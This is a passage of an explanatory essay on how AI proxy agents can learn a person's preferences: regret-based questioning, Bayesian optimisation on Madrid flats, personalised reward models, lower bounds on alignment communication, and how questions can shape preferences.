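B is the cautious choice, and if a loss of 0.3 is acceptable, the agent can choose it without asking anything. Otherwise, it asks whether the person prefers A or B. If the person prefers A, *w* is above 0.57 and A is the best of the three flats. If the person prefers B, the agent asks them to compare B and C. A preference for C means *w* is below 0.375 and C is best. A preference for B means *w* is between 0.375 and 0.57, and B is best throughout that range. At most two comparisons therefore reduce the regret to zero, although the agent may still know *w* only to within about a fifth of its possible range.

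*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a program that chooses which questions to ask. It compares the option it would pick now with the alternative that could be better by the largest margin, then asks the question that could reduce that margin the most.

The guarantee depends on error-free answers. A person who says "B" but means "A" rules out their true weight, and the agent may then report zero regret for the wrong flat. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) notes that contradictory answers can leave no weights that fit, and that computing regret can be too slow for a live conversation. The paper instead fits a statistical model in which people sometimes choose the worse option. Regret methods also give no advance limit on the number of questions, according to *Preference Elicitation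 for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*.

### Renting a flat after 25 comparisons

Preferential Bayesian optimisation suits choices where nobody can write down a formula for utility. The agent assumes that similar options have similar utilities. It gives every option an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty, and revises both after each comparison. One common rule then picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. The questions therefore focus increasingly on options the person might want.

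*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) tested preference elicitation on flats in Madrid described by 12 features. A neural network compressed the features to six numbers, so the agent had a smaller space to search. To give the agent a prior, a language model interviewed the user and ranked the features by importance. A program then drew random weights that tended to follow the ranking and used them to answer five practice comparisons on the user's behalf. After that, the agent asked the user to make 25 real comparisons.

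| Design, with simulated users played by a language model | Pairs of flats ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Standard method, hand-written prior | 53.9% |
| Compressed features, weights set directly by the interviewer | 48.8% |
| Compressed features, hand-written prior | 60.5% |
| Compressed features, interviewer's ranking | 61.3% |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so 25 answers improved accuracy by about 11 percentage points over chance. Most of the gain over the standard method came from compressing the features. The interview improved accuracy by only 0.8 points over the hand-written prior, well within the 2.4-point margin of error. When the interviewer stated exact weights, accuracy dropped early and had not recovered after 25 answers, probably because the agent was too confident in wrong weights.

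Eichelbeck and colleagues suggest that the hand-written prior did well because it favoured low prices, as all four types of simulated user did. An interview should be more useful for people with unusual tastes, because a general prior fits them badly, but nobody has yet tested this design on real people.

### Learning from other people's answers

Data on other people can also supply a prior. Developers of chatbots train a reward model, a program that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, on comparisons made by many people. A personalised version splits the score into shared components:

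score for one person = the sum of (that person's weight on a component × the reply's score on it).

A program can model each person's preferences as a weighted combination of shared components, which might correspond to formality or brevity. It learns the components from the whole group, so a new person's answers only have to determine a few weights. *LoRe* (2025) and Shenfeld and colleagues both take this approach. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, using more than six components added little accuracy.

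Their main tests used PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people around the world, to which they added ratings by language models playing those people. After five answers, a simulated user preferred the personalised reply to the standard one 76.7% of the time, and after ten answers 80.2%. When the chatbot instead followed the instructions that PRISM's participants had written for it, the figure was 61.9%. (In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, two well-chosen answers already matched a written instruction.)

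Twenty-eight volunteers each made 15 comparisons to teach the program and 15 more to test it. They preferred the personalised reply 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57% to 77%. However, the program may have improved the replies by learning what nearly everyone likes rather than each volunteer's tastes. Testing this would require showing each volunteer replies tailored to somebody else.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran a test of this kind on real people's ratings. They split each person's weights into a part shared by everyone and a part specific to that person, then removed the individual part. On Community Alignment, a large collection of comparisons from five countries, the shared part raised prediction accuracy from 64% to 67%. The individual part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage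 point, and it did not improve predictions even for people who had made 250 or more comparisons.

For people who were not in the model's training data, using five of their answers lowered the share of correct predictions by 1.2 percentage points, because the program fitted the noise in those answers. With up to 50 answers, the program never beat the shared model.

| Study | Who answered | Answers per person | Result |
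|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | simulated users | 5 | personalised reply preferred 76.7% of the time |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | simulated users | 10 | personalised reply preferred 80.2% of the time |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 volunteers | 15 | personalised reply preferred 67% of the time |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 60 real raters | 5 | 1.2 points less accurate than the shared model |
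| Eldagla and colleagues | 60 real raters | up to 50 | no gain over the shared model |
| Eichelbeck and colleagues | simulated tenants | 25 | 61.3% of pairs ranked correctly |

The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. With artificial users who often wanted opposite things, personal weights predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single set of weights shared by all users. When Eldagla and colleagues planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They don't rule out weaker tastes, or tastes that the method's components can't express.

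This probably explains most of the conflict with Shenfeld and colleagues, whose simulated users were more consistent and easier to tell apart than real raters. LoRe's published results can't resolve the conflict, because a bug in the released code affected its accuracy figures, according to Eldagla and colleagues, who corresponded with its developers. When Eldagla and colleagues tried to replicate LoRe, their closest version predicted real ratings worse than a model with no personalisation.

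For chatbot replies, an agent should start from what most people like and depart from it only after the user has given many consistent answers. This may not hold in other domains. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, thirteen real choices between lotteries improved predictions by nine points. An agent buying clothes also can't rely on the average person's size.

### Spreading the cost over many decisions

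Twenty exchanges are a lot for one purchase. If the agent reuses the answers for five purchases, the average is four exchanges per purchase, the same as asking four new questions each time. Over twenty purchases, the average falls to one.

The calculation assumes that preferences stay the same and carry over fully from one decision to the next. If each purchase still needs one new question, *n* purchases take 20 + *n* questions, compared with 4*n* when the agent starts afresh each time, so learning in advance saves questions only from the seventh purchase on. If the person's tastes change so much that the agent has to start again after every four purchases, learning in advance never saves questions.

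How well the knowledge carries over also depends on what the agent has learned. Suppose the agent from the earlier example has shown that B is the best of three flats. A fourth flat, D, then comes on the market, scoring 0.75 for cheapness and 0.5 for location. For some of the weights still possible, D is better than B by up to 0.043, so choosing B no longer guarantees zero regret. But the range for *w* is still valid, and from that range alone the agent can work out that D could be worse than B by at most 0.006. This is why the heart transplant study was designed to learn each person's weights.

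Some knowledge of a person's preferences won't carry over to later decisions at all. For instance, knowing that someone likes snowboards is a poor guide to whether they want another once they own one, as in Project Deal.

### Lower bounds for alignment

If learning one person's taste in flats takes a lot of communication, teaching an AI system everything people care about should take far more. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) set out to measure how much it takes. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the current version of the results.

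The model has *N* participants, people and AI systems, and *M* objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a value from 0 to 1 to every possible situation. The participants have different information and may start from different priors. They exchange messages until, for each objective, their estimates of its expected value very probably lie within ε of each other. Nayebi proves that in the worst case any procedure needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

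*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives therefore at least doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of participants at least quadruples it. Like Nisan and Segal's bound, this one holds even with unlimited computing power, and it assumes perfectly rational participants and noiseless messages.

A stronger bound applies when the participants first work out a common prior in a particular way and each message shifts their beliefs by only a limited factor. The amount of communication then also grows with the number of possible situations, multiplied by how far apart the priors were. Thirty yes-or-no features describe more than a billion situations. Participants with limited computing power who learn by sampling situations may also have to draw about a million samples before meeting a one-in-a-million case on which they disagree. Nayebi concludes that such training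 will always miss some rare, harmful cases.

These worst-case results show that some objectives and priors require this much effort, and the proof can use objectives that have nothing in common. If the objectives share a structure, as attributes do in a weighted sum, one answer can tell the agent about several of them. The model also requires agreement on the expected value of every objective, while a proxy agent only has to choose well. The agent that picked flat B made the best choice without an accurate estimate of the person's weights.

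Nayebi gives a similar reply. The model can also represent agreement on the best action alone, and Nayebi advises choosing a small set of objectives and testing the situations where mistakes do the most harm. The bounds are therefore a strong argument against trying to write down all human values, but they are a much weaker objection to an agent with a narrow task such as buying coats.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) also considers a complete description of someone's preferences infeasible, and compares it to a contract that covers every eventuality. But it cites a model by Annie Liang in which partial knowledge can fail. In the model, AI "clones" search an unlimited population for a good match for the person they represent. When a match depends on enough characteristics, even small errors in the clones lead to worse matches than the person would find by meeting just two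 people.

Errors that agents share can also harm people the agents don't represent. Hadfield and Koh note that market prices still reflect what people want if agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But agents that fill gaps in their knowledge with the same pooled prior would tend to make the same mistakes. A question may therefore be worth slightly more to the market than to the person who answers it.

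### When questions change the preferences

These calculations all assume that the person has a preference before the agent asks about it. Psychologists have good evidence that people often construct a preference while answering. Query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, holds that people judge an item by asking themselves a series of questions, such as what the reasons are for owning it and what the reasons are against. People think of more reasons in response to the first question than to later ones, and answering it can suppress their answers to the later ones.

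The theory may explain why people usually demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Sellers tend to think first of reasons to own the object, and buyers of reasons not to. When experimenters asked people to consider these reasons in the opposite order, the price gap shrank or disappeared.

A proxy agent's questions can have the same effect. Suppose a jacket costs $70, and a shopper values it at $80 if the agent first asks about its advantages but at $60 if the agent first asks what else the money could buy. Further questions might narrow either figure to within a dollar, but whether the agent should buy the jacket would still depend on which question came first. The noise formula doesn't cover this case because the deviations are all in the same direction and there may be no true value to deviate from.

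Questions can also help people form better preferences. Larson and Sandholm's dispatcher has to plan the routes before naming a price, and a shopper may realize only when asked that a coat has to fit over a suit. A designer can't easily distinguish this kind of help from influence, since both change the person's answer. An agent can at least ask an important question in two ways, though this takes one more exchange. If the answers differ enough to change the decision, asking for more precision is pointless, and the agent should show the person both answers and let them decide.
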